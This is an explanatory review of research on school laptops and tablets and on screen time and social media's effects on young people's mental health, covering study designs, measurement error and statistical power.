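| Pupils who used a computer at school for entertainment in the past week | 52% | 66% |
| Pupils who used one at school for schoolwork in the past week | 57% | 67% |
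| Pupils who took an XO home | 2% | 21% |

Laptop schools had more than four times as many XO laptops per pupil as other schools, but their teachers reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more, which is not a statistically significant difference. The programme was supposed to give teachers 40 hours of training. More than a third of teachers in laptop schools reported none, and teachers in laptop schools as a group did no better than other teachers on a test of using the XO.

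The pupils did learn to use the laptop. They scored 0.4 SD higher on a test of XO skills, and perhaps 0.17 SD higher on ordinary PCs, but no better on internet skills. On tests of abstract reasoning, vocabulary and processing speed, the combined difference was 0.14 SD and not significant, so the cognitive gains reported in the 2012 paper remain unconfirmed.

The survey makes the null result on exams easier to understand, because laptops that hardly change lessons are unlikely to change what pupils learn in them. But the survey doesn't show that using the laptops more in lessons would have raised scores. Testing that would take another trial, with teachers randomly assigned to use the laptops in different ways.

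### How the comparison survived

Comparison schools had almost no XOs until 2011, when the government began sending them some. They had 0.25 per pupil by 2013 and 0.44 by 2019. The laptop schools still had about one per pupil in 2019, partly because enrolment had fallen. The average comparison school shrank from 61 pupils to 33 over the decade, and laptop schools shrank about as much, so a school could lose many machines and still have one for each pupil.

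The gap in 2019 was therefore about 0.6 laptops per pupil. Under the rule for diluted comparisons, a study starting that year would have needed nearly three times as many schools as one comparing schools that had a laptop for every pupil with schools that had none.

Some laptops in the equipped schools broke or went missing from 2014 onwards. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that their findings hold for older cohorts and earlier years alone, when the gap in laptop access was wider. This addresses the concern that late sharing and breakage hid a benefit. However, the comparison schools also had computers. By 2010 about 60% of them had at least one desktop, and by 2013 more than 80% had at least one XO laptop. The trial therefore measures the benefit of giving each child a laptop compared with having a few computers per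 school, which is what a ministry deciding on a mass purchase would want to know.

The XO is now obsolete, so the trial is of limited use to a school buying devices today. The XO ran offline with a fixed set of programs, so a null result for it is weak evidence about an internet-connected tablet whose software adjusts to each pupil's answers.

### Tablets in France

France spent about €1 billion on its Digital Plan, which supplied tablets and laptops to about 3,000 middle schools and 3,500 primary schools from 2015. Regional education authorities nominated schools, partly according to whether they had the infrastructure for mobile devices, and the ministry accepted every nominee. Because schools were not chosen at random, those that received devices may well have been readier than others to use technology, and perhaps better run.

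Azmat, Fougère and colleagues (2022), in *L'impact du numérique sur les apprentissages des élèves*, followed nearly 5,000 pupils from the second year of middle school, at about age twelve, to the start of upper secondary school. To address the selection problem, they used entropy balancing, which weights the pupils in unequipped schools so that, on average, they match the equipped group on every characteristic the researchers chose to balance. Pupils with their own tablet scored 0.09 to 0.25 SD higher in French and maths, depending on the test and the year. Where classes shared a set of tablets, the gain ranged from nothing to 0.11 SD.

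*Digital Tools in the Classroom* (Azmat, Fougère and Lobut, 2025) reanalysed the same plan and also found large positive effects on academic skills on average, with wide variation between pupils, schools and teachers. The two studies disagree on other skills. The 2022 report found no average effect on digital skills, and none on creativity or collaboration, while the 2025 paper found that digital skills and collaboration improved and creativity got worse. I therefore trust the academic results more than the rest.

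 The academic results still assume that equipped and unequipped schools with the same recorded characteristics would otherwise have done equally well.

*L’impact de la dotation en équipement numérique sur les apprentissages scolaires* (Bechichi, Charpentier and colleagues, 2026), a study of the plan's primary schools, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. About 26% of primary schools feeding a selected middle school got devices, and hardly any others did. The researchers therefore compared pupils from the two groups of primary schools on national tests at the start of middle school, before the middle school's own tablets could have taught them much. They then scaled the difference up, because most of the primary schools feeding selected middle schools had received no devices.

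They found no notable effect in French or maths. A direct comparison of equipped and unequipped primary schools gave different results, so they infer that the equipped schools differed in ways nobody had recorded. The lack of an effect doesn't refute the middle-school results, since the primary pupils were younger and one in five of the primary teachers surveyed never used a computer or tablet with their class. But the same kind of unrecorded difference could have inflated the middle-school estimates.

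### One district in North Carolina

Mooresville, a district of about 5,800 pupils north of Charlotte, began preparing in 2007 and gave a laptop to every pupil from fourth grade up in two stages, in August 2008 and August 2009. It trained teachers to redesign their lessons around the laptops. The share of pupils judged proficient on state tests rose from 73% to 88%, and national newspapers and television presented the district as a model.

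Hull and Duch's *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (2017) compares that rise with the change in scores in neighbouring counties where no district had a comparable programme. Baseline scores from 2006 already existed because North Carolina tests every pupil in grades three to eight each year. Mooresville's change in maths scores since 2008, minus the neighbours' change, was 0.09 SD in 2010, 0.10 in 2011, 0.15 in 2012 and 0.17 in 2013. In reading, the difference reached 0.14 SD in 2012 and fell to 0.07 in 2013.

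Mooresville's early gains are less certain than its later ones. According to The Hechinger Report's *Putting an ed tech darling in context*, which covers the 2018 journal version of the study, Mooresville did no better than neighbouring districts in the first three years. Most of the celebrated rise in scores also occurred in those districts.

The study includes about 2,000 Mooresville pupils a year, but only one district adopted the programme. Anything else that changed there and not in the neighbouring counties would show up as an effect of the laptops. The district also changed its teaching methods when it introduced the laptops, and Hull and Duch had no records of how individual teachers used the machines. Their estimate is for the combined effect of the laptops, the new teaching methods and the training.

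### Effects that change with years of use

An evaluation of Mooresville that stopped after two years would have found a small gain or none. Hull attributes this to early resistance from some teachers and the time that training took. But pupils tested in 2013 had also had laptops for longer than those tested in 2010, so the scores don't show whether schools got better at using laptops or children benefited from using them for years.

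Each group of second graders in the Peruvian exams had used laptops for about the same time, so if schools had been learning to use the machines, later groups should have gained more than earlier ones. Over eight years they did not. Waiting longer did change the result for internet access in Peruvian primary schools. A 2023 study by Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, cited by Cueto and colleagues, tracked second-grade scores before and after schools got connected and found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five.

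### Why there is no single verdict on computers

The lottery in Peru produced a null result, while the two studies without a lottery, in French middle schools and Mooresville, found gains. One explanation is that these weaker designs overstated the benefits of the devices, because keen and well-run schools get them first. The null result for French primary schools fits that explanation, as does the American software trial.

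The other explanation is that the programmes themselves differed. Mooresville had prepared for a year, its pupils had internet access at school, and its teachers redesigned their lessons. In rural Peru, lessons barely changed. VoxDev's *Using EdTech in the classroom*, a review of research in poorer countries, concludes that hardware alone is very unlikely to improve learning, and the Peruvian survey fits this.

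Even the studies that found gains differ on who benefited. From the end of the third year of middle school, the gains from individual tablets in France were generally larger for disadvantaged pupils. In Mooresville, pupils poor enough for free school lunches showed no significant gain. A minister who wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils would draw opposite conclusions from the two studies.

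To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to assign schools by lottery to a programme like Mooresville's, including its preparation and training, and follow them for at least five years. Peru's experience suggests that they should also enter more schools in the lottery than the first evaluation needs and agree beforehand how long the comparison schools will wait for the programme.

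## Screen time research, from television to phones

Peru's government could assign laptops by lottery because it was buying them. Families bought their own televisions, so nobody could assign those at random. But television signals reached some towns years before others, for reasons that had little to do with the people who lived there. Researchers used these differences in timing to study television's effects at least twice, once as the signal was spreading and once about half a century later.

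### Towns where television came late

In 1973 a small Canadian town got television for the first time. Poor reception had kept it out until then. *The Town Without Television*, McMillen's documentary comic about the research, describes how the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her team arrived just before broadcasts began so they could study the residents before and after. They called the town Notel. They also studied two similar towns that already had television, Unitel with one channel and Multitel with four, and went back to all three two years later.

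The best-known result concerns aggression. Observers recorded how often 45 first- and second-grade children hit, shoved or bit other children. Two years after television arrived, the rate in Notel had risen by 160%, while the rates in the other two towns had not changed significantly, according to a 1992 summary by the epidemiologist Brandon Centerwall in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

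The study had a baseline and comparison groups, but only 45 children, or about 15 per town. Comparisons between groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. As with the small studies of school software, the measured effect is probably larger than the true one, even if television did make the children rougher. The study also shares Mooresville's weakness, since only one town got television.

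Other scholars relied on the study anyway. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 2000 that television had weakened community life, and the economist Benjamin Olken points out that Williams's 1986 book on the three towns was the only study Putnam could use to establish cause. Olken compared Indonesian villages with better and worse reception and found that each extra television channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups in a village.

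The later study of American children, *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008), needed no fieldwork because it combined existing test scores with differences in when television reached each city. Regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years before others. The scores came from the sociologist James Coleman's 1965 study of more than 300,000 pupils aged 11, 14 and 17 (Tonn, 2006, *Television and Achievement*).

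Coleman's 17-year-olds were born in about 1948 and his 11-year-olds in about 1954. In a city where television began in 1948, both groups could watch it from infancy. In a city where it began in 1954, the 11-year-olds could watch from infancy, but the 17-year-olds had no television until they were old enough for school. If preschool television lowers scores, the 11-year-olds' scores relative to the 17-year-olds' should be lower in the 1954 city than in the 1948 city. This comparison removes any lasting difference between the cities, such as parents' income, and any difference between the age groups that both cities share.

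Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that an extra year of preschool television raised average test scores by about 0.02 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gains in reading and general knowledge were marginally significant. The data rule out losses greater than about 0.03 SD per year of television. If the effects of each year simply add up, a loss of up to 0.15 SD over five preschool years remains possible, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to the 44th. The study also concerns the programmes of the 1950s, which are a poor guide to the effects of phones.

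About half of American homes had a television by 1954, so the evidence lag for test scores was about 54 years. Most of that delay was avoidable. Coleman's scores dated from 1965 and the stations' opening dates were known, so somebody could have made the comparison by about 1970. Probably nobody did because economists rarely treated accidental differences in timing as natural experiments until decades later.

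### Starting again with each technology

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that worries about a technology usually end when people start to fear a newer one, and the research starts again. By 2008, for example, few parents were worrying about what television had done to people born in 1950. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolled back down.

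Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar warnings followed about comic books, television, video games and social media.

Orben describes four stages. Parents and commentators become alarmed by a technology that has begun to fill children's free time. Politicians, who gain from being seen to protect children, turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start by asking whether the technology harms children in general, because they have no theory from earlier technologies to build on. Over the years they move on to better questions, such as which children and which content, and whether unhappy children simply use the technology more. Then a new technology arrives, and other scientists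 start again with the general question.

Alarms about new technologies are not false just because they recur. Fear of radio mostly faded without strong evidence either way, so that history does not show whether radio did no damage or people stopped looking for it. Orben notes that early research on television found no increase in aggression, yet an American government task force later named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour. Gentzkow and Shapiro's result is about test scores, so it does not settle that dispute.

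Her explanation of why the research is slow is more convincing. She recommends that researchers study one distinctive use of a technology in a specified group over a stated period, report the size of the effect, and acknowledge that causation may go in both directions. Much research on phones has instead relied on the total hours a person spends on screens.

### What an hour of screen time measures

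Measures of screen time count a video call with a grandparent, an algebra exercise, a horror film and an evening of cruel messages toward the same total. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that this total can reflect several different things. Long hours may affect teenagers by replacing sleep or exercise, or through what they see on the screen. If one use helps and another does equal harm, a study of total hours will find no effect, and it will not help parents decide which use to allow.

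Screen time figures are also usually guesses, because most researchers ask people how long they spend on screens instead of recording it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, collected studies that had both asked and recorded. Across 66 comparisons covering 52,007 people, self-reports correlated with device logs at 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Questionnaires about "problematic" use had a weaker correlation, 0.25.

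Parry and colleagues also compared average self-reports with average logged use in 49 cases. Only three self-reported averages fell within 5% of the logged ones. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard percentage.

People find phone use hard to estimate because it comes in many short bursts, often while they are doing something else. Logs have errors too, such as counting apps that run in the background. If those errors are random, self-reports track true use somewhat better than the correlation of 0.38 suggests. Only two of the estimates came from adolescents, the group most of the debate is about, so the figure for them could be quite different.

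### What the errors do to a result

Suppose teenagers' true hours on their phones correlate with depressive symptoms at 0.20, and their self-reported hours correlate with their true hours at 0.4. If the errors in the self-reports have nothing to do with depression, a researcher using self-reports will find a correlation of

0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08

Only the part of a self-report that follows true use can be linked with depression. The rest is noise.

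A study needs about 7.85 / r² people for 80% power to detect a correlation of r, which is about 200 people for a correlation of 0.20 and about 1,230 for one of 0.08. Large surveys easily reach that size, but they still underestimate the correlation. The share of the variation in depression that screen time accounts for is the square of the correlation. Measuring a correlation of 0.20 as 0.08 therefore lowers the estimated share from 4% to 0.64%, and phones appear to matter much less than they do.

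This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, which may well be false. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used media, and one in which it depended on their well-being. If depressed teenagers tend to overestimate their hours, perhaps out of guilt, and the errors correlate with depression at 0.1, that adds about 0.09 to the correlation between reported hours and depression.

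| True correlation | Errors unrelated to depression | Depressed teenagers overestimate | Depressed teenagers underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.08 or 0.09 therefore cannot tell whether it reflects a real link weakened by noise or depressed teenagers misjudging their screen time. A larger sample would not settle the question, but logging phone use for even a few hundred participants would help by showing who misjudges their use and in which direction.

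Studies that use time diaries, in which people write down what they did each day, give some reason to suspect bias. Orben found that diaries agreed poorly with the hours teenagers remembered, and that remembered hours had the most negative links with well-being. But a diary covers only a day or two, so it is a noisy measure of usual habits, and that noise would also weaken any link with well-being.

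### Hundreds of millions of ways to analyse a survey

Researchers also drew different conclusions from the same surveys, because they could choose which questions to use as measures of well-being and which factors to adjust for. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, tried to remove that freedom with a specification-curve analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results.

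Orben and Przybylski used three surveys, which covered 355,358 adolescents between 2007 and 2016. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis, Orben explains how researchers' choices multiply the number of possible analyses. The American Youth Risk Behavior Survey has five questions on mental health and suicide, which researchers can combine in 31 ways and score in two ways. It also has three measures of technology use, and researchers can adjust for background factors or not. That makes 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 analyses. The British Millennium Cohort Study has many more questions and allows about 604 million analyses, of which Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004.

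| Survey | Analyses | Median link, all technology | Median link, social media only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | no separate question |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 20,004 | −0.032 | −0.056 |

A link of −0.035 means that a teenager whose technology use is one SD above average has well-being 0.035 SD below average. To check that the links were more than chance, Orben and Przybylski created 500 artificial versions of each survey in which technology and well-being were unrelated. None produced a median link as large as the real one. So a link exists, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the British data, wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with well-being than technology use did, and in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, eating potatoes had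 a negative link almost as strong as technology use. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

*Underestimating digital media harm* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2020) replied in the same journal. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, are the best-known advocates of the view that social media has harmed teenagers. They object to averaging. If social media is linked with depression and television is not, an average over both will look harmless, and pooling boys with girls will weaken a link that is stronger among girls. In *But Aren't the Links Between Social Media Use and Depression Small*, Twenge says that her team used the same technique and found substantial links between social media and mental health, especially for girls. She also cites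 a Spanish group whose own re-analysis found 1.88 times the odds of suicidal thoughts.

Orben's figures support part of this objection, since the link for social media alone is more negative than the overall link in both surveys that asked about it. The two sides' descriptions of the data are also closer than they sound. Suppose social media use correlates with depressive symptoms at 0.15, which is about 2% of the variation, and 10% of teenagers score above the cutoff for depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of light users (one standard deviation below average use) are above the cutoff, compared with about 16% of heavy users (two standard deviations above). The same result can be described as 2% of the variation, which sounds trivial, or as double the risk, which sounds alarming.

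The comparison between technology use and wearing glasses is weaker than it looks, because teenagers know whether they wear glasses but have only a rough idea of how long they spend on their phones. Reporting errors therefore shrink the measured link between technology use and well-being much more than the link for glasses. If self-reported use correlates with true use at 0.4 and the errors are unrelated to well-being, the British link of −0.042 in that comparison would really be about −0.1, which is larger than the −0.061 for glasses. But the errors may be related to well-being. The median link was −0.046 when British teenagers rated their own well-being and about zero when their parents rated it. Unhappy teenagers may exaggerate their hours, or parents may fail to notice unhappiness.

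The choice of background factors made an even bigger difference. In the British survey the median link was −0.068 without adjustment and −0.005 with it. The adjustments included how close teenagers were to their parents and how they felt about school. Adjusting for closeness to parents is right if distant parents make a teenager both unhappy and more likely to be online. But if heavy phone use damages the relationship with parents, the adjustment removes part of the harm the study is meant to find. Running both versions is an advance because it shows the disagreement, but if one analysis is right and the other wrong, their median will still be wrong.

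Similar arguments continue. Critics accused Przybylski and Vuorre of "blending" different years, ages, countries and technologies, and in their 2025 reply the two denied having combined the years. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) linked social media use to life satisfaction among more than 270,000 pupils in 47 countries, again by asking pupils how many hours a day they used it. None of these surveys can show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Researchers try to answer that question with experiments in which people leave social media.

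### Reviews of weak studies

Most policymakers will never read the original studies, so reviews strongly influence what they believe. Mansfield and colleagues examined 25 reviews of technology and young people's mental health published since January 2020. They chose the reviews that received the most attention online, so the sample is a good guide to what the public hears but not to the best work in the field.

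Twelve of the 25 were systematic reviews, which follow a set procedure for finding studies. Eleven of those assessed the quality of the studies, but only four used the assessment when drawing their conclusions. Two of those four found that higher-quality studies reported smaller effects or agreed more with one another. Links were also weaker in studies that adjusted for the young person's earlier mental health, as one would expect if some teenagers were unhappy before they began using screens heavily.

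The appendix by Mansfield and colleagues assesses each review separately. The review that got the most online attention covered 50 studies of social media, body image and eating disorders. Thirty of them measured participants only once, yet the review interpreted the correlations as effects of social media. Another review reported, from five studies, that each extra hour of social media went with a 13% increase in depressive symptoms. A third found a link between social media and depression in North America, Europe and other richer regions but none in the Global South, where far fewer of the studies were done.

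Mansfield and colleagues are not neutral, since two of them, Przybylski and Vuorre, declare that they are contributing to a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a research non-profit. Their criticism of the reviews is easy to check, whatever their motives. Their view that the evidence does not support drastic policy is a separate judgement, because weak studies cannot show that social media is safe either.

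Mansfield and colleagues expect researchers to repeat the mistake with artificial intelligence. In 2023 the British regulator Ofcom found that four in five teenagers aged 13 to 17 were already using generative AI, along with two in five children aged 7 to 12. Mansfield and colleagues argue that asking children how many hours they use AI would be even worse than asking the same about social media, since AI will be part of so many of their apps. They want data on which AI applications children use, and would start by interviewing children to learn what is worth measuring.

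### What paediatricians told parents

Paediatricians had to advise parents long before researchers settled these questions. Orben reports that a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics*, the journal of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), warned doctors not to play down television's effects "simply because the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research".

The academy's advice became the "2x2 rule" of no screens before age two and at most two hours a day after that. The advice on babies dates from 1999. There was little research on babies watching television, so the advice drew mainly on research into babies' need for contact with adults. The two-hour limit drew largely on correlations between heavy viewing and problems such as obesity and aggression, which don't show that harm begins at two hours.

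According to Mansfield and colleagues, the academy replaced the rule in 2016 after a review found too little evidence for specific time limits. It kept some limits for young children, advising parents to avoid screens other than video calls before 18 months and to allow one hour a day of good programmes between the ages of two and five. For older children it dropped the daily limit and asked each family to make its own plan that protected sleep and exercise. The academy's newer guidance for parents, the "5 Cs", covers the individual child, the content, whether the child relies on screens to calm down, what screens crowd out, and communication within the family.

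This advice addresses the criticism of screen time as a measure much better, because it covers what the child is doing and what the child is missing. The research behind it includes studies of sleep and studies showing that toddlers learn less from a video than from a person in the room. These studies support individual parts of the advice, but no large trial has shown that children are better off when their families follow all five Cs.

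In 2019 the World Health Organization returned to hourly limits, recommending no more than one hour of screen time a day for children aged two to four. It made this a strong recommendation, although it graded the evidence as very low quality. That is defensible for toddlers, since a parent can follow a number and a small child loses little from watching an hour less television. Mansfield and colleagues object that time limits for older children put the responsibility on parents instead of on companies that show children harmful content. Governments have also struggled to make such limits work. From 2011 to 2021 South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and six in the morning, and research suggested that the law had no effect.

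## Social media and teenagers' mental health: what outside researchers could find

Between 2008 and 2018, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83%. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) cite this figure from a government survey in *Social Media and Mental Health*, and report that suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicides also became more common among young people. In 2021, 29% of American high-school students said their mental health had been poor in the past month, according to *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*.

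Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, and by the early 2010s teenagers could use social media on smartphones. Twenge and Haidt argue that this was a main cause of the rise. They have some support from the fact that young adults' mental health worsened faster than older people's, which a cause that affected every age equally can't explain.

But a national trend has no comparison group. Other things changed in the same years, including how willing teenagers were to admit to depression and how often doctors asked about it. A rise in suicides is harder to explain that way. Researchers can also choose among several dates for a technology's arrival. Dean Eckles, who studies social networks at MIT and has worked for Facebook, complains in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) about charts that mark a technology's introduction with a vertical line. Someone drawing that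 line for social media could choose 2006, or the year Instagram launched, or the year most teenagers had a smartphone, and one of these will probably fall just before the rise begins.

### Facebook's launch, one college at a time

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges gradually over the next two and a half years, partly because its servers could not handle everyone at once. Students needed a college email address to join, and most joined once they could. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges admitted had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates.

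Researchers had a baseline by luck, because the American College Health Association had surveyed students about their health twice a year for its own purposes, using the same questions from 2000 to 2008. Braghieri and colleagues obtained more than 430,000 responses. They worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list the colleges it had opened to. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

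"Social Media and Mental Health" estimates that Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations, which it equates to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. It also calculates that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions it calls relatively strong. That calculation deserves much less weight than the first estimate, because the data cover at most two and a half years after Facebook's launch.

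The harm was greater among students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with other people's.

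The design has an advantage over most later studies because nearly a whole campus joined at about the same time. The estimate therefore includes spillover, such as the effect on a student whose friends have all started organising parties online.

The study's main weakness is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It began with elite universities and reached community colleges late, and Eckles points out that students in the earliest group already reported worse mental health before Facebook existed. That gap was about as large as the estimated effect. Without the earliest group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the latest group. The result therefore depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, students' mental health at places like Harvard and Duke would have changed by the same amount as at community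 colleges.

Braghieri and colleagues replied to Eckles that the earliest group had used Facebook for longest and may have included more vulnerable students, so leaving it out could understate the harm. Eckles answered that the mental health of a higher-risk group might have followed a different path even without Facebook. Neither argument settles the matter, and the two estimates, 0.059 and 0.085, are well within each other's margin of error. The researchers also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different numbers of semesters. This comparison, which Eckles didn't assess, doesn't depend on colleges resembling one another. It also pointed to harm, which grew with exposure.

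More detailed data might have helped. To protect colleges' privacy, the association removed their names and gave only the semester when each one got Facebook, so the researchers could not compare similar colleges that got it a few weeks apart.

Most American college students could use Facebook by the end of 2005, and the study came out in 2022, an evidence lag of 17 years. By then Facebook was a different product from the one the students had used, which had no news feed.

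### Paying people to leave

Once everyone could join Facebook, researchers could no longer study its arrival, so economists paid users to leave temporarily. In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited Facebook users through advertisements and randomised 2,897 of them. Their main analysis covered people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They reported in 2020 that deactivation raised an index of well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

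Two of them then led a study about twenty times larger, this time with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They randomly chose 27% of the users to receive $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for the first week only. Before and after, everyone answered three questions about how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

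People who left Facebook for the full six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the others, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. For comparison, trials of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy find an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own, but not after the correction the researchers had promised to make for testing 61 outcomes.

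Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram produced an improvement of 0.111 SD. The estimates for young men and for older men and women were less than half as large. People worried about Instagram would predict this pattern, but the researchers had not planned the breakdown in advance, and the differences between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Phone records from about a quarter of the participants show that people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less but cut their total phone time by only 9 minutes. The trial therefore measured the effect of swapping Instagram for TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If these were as bad for people as Instagram, the measured effect would be zero.

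The trial also tested the survey methods behind most of the earlier evidence. Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data and got estimates that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. A researcher using only surveys could not have known whether to adjust an estimate up or down.

Meta's co-operation made the trial possible. The company put invitations at the top of 10.6 million Facebook feeds, deactivated participants' accounts, and supplied records of who logged back in. The outside academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Less than 1% of the people invited took part, and all participants were at least 18.

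### The few trials with teenagers

Pew Research Center surveys found that about half of American teenagers were using social networking sites by the end of 2006. Twenty years later, the published trials of under-18s are too small to detect effects like those found in adults. In a Danish trial with 181 children and adolescents from 89 families, cutting leisure screen time for two weeks reduced behavioural difficulties. But the trial restricted television and games as well as social media, and with about 90 children per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or larger. A British pilot, *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence*, had 82 participants and mainly tested whether teenagers would put up with three weeks offline.

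The British government paid the research company Savanta to try three kinds of social media restriction on 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study of how the teenagers experienced the restrictions, so it gives no effect size.

Researchers have started larger trials recently. The table lists the main ones alongside the two small ones.

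| Trial | Ages | What changes | Length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish families | Children and adolescents | Less leisure screen use of all kinds | 2 weeks | 181 |
| British pilot | 13–18 | No smartphone or social media | 3 weeks | 82 |
| NOMO app, England and Wales | School years 9 and 10 | App that rewards pupils for using phones less | November 2025 to March 2026 | Whole schools compared |
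| Bradford | 12–15 | One hour of social media a day, none at night | 6 weeks | Target 4,500 |
| American payments trial | Adolescents | Money and commitment devices to cut use | Study runs to December 2027 | Not public |

The Bradford trial, in the north of England, is the most informative for the question that parents ask. According to its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers will randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups in 10 to 12 secondary schools. Half will install an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it between 9 pm and 7 am. The other half will install the same app, but it will only record what they do. All the pupils will answer questions about anxiety, the main outcome, at the start and after six weeks. In the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, Orben, one of the trial's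 two leaders, calls it the world's first trial of social media limits among healthy teenagers.

Because friends are mostly in the same year, randomising year groups means that most of a pupil's friends face the same limits, but it also reduces statistical power. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, a trial with 36 year groups of 125 pupils has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 SD. Adjusting for the questionnaire at the start might bring this down to around 0.11 SD. An effect of 0.06 SD, like the one for adults leaving Facebook, could easily be missed. Pupils who run out of time on their phones may also be able to switch to a tablet.

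The trial ends in May 2027. If it is the first large trial with a published effect of social media on teenagers' mental health, the evidence lag for under-18s will be about 21 years.

### What a short break can miss

All of these experiments remove social media from people who already use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this is a poor way to find out what social media did to them. Suppose researchers stopped half of a group of long-time users of the language app Duolingo from practising Spanish for a week. Both halves would still speak it about equally well, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a girl who came to dislike her body over three years on Instagram may still dislike it after a month away.

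A break can also make people feel worse before they feel better. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look good for mood and weight. There is some evidence of a similar effect with social media. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites an experiment in which people who stayed off social media became lonelier and less happy during the break. However, *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* found that a one-week restriction did not increase people's desire to use social media.

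A teenager who quits social media alone misses the plans her classmates make in a group chat, but if the whole class quit, they might make those plans at lunch. *Adolescent Social Media Use and Welfare*, an American survey experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, asked adolescents about giving up all social media together with other participants in their class or whole school. The answers to such questions can show whether teenagers stay on a platform partly because everyone else does, but not how a class would feel after quitting.

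Effects on groups can be much larger than effects on individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook showed American users which of their friends had voted. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and the friends of those who saw it cast another 280,000. A trial that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes. Group effects could also shrink the total, so short trials may understate or overstate the true harm.

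If withdrawal or slow recovery were hiding the benefits of quitting, longer breaks should generally show larger benefits, but so far they haven't done so reliably. The six-week trial in 2020 found smaller effects than the four-week trial in 2018, although the two differed in other ways. In other experiments, breaks of up to four weeks had no effect on daily well-being, and neither did limiting use to ten minutes a day for nine weeks. No trial has lasted long enough to test for harms that take years to build up or heal.

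A better test would follow children as they start using social media. The trial site Power lists a Georgetown University field experiment with 11- to 14-year-olds who are getting their first smartphone. Measuring children at that point would give researchers a baseline from before most of their exposure, which studies of people quitting can't provide.

### Why a break can look better than it is

People who give up social media for a study know they have given it up, and most have read that social media is bad for them. When asked how they feel, some will say "better" because they expect to feel better or because they think the researchers hope so. Drug trials deal with this by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, but researchers have no equivalent for social media.

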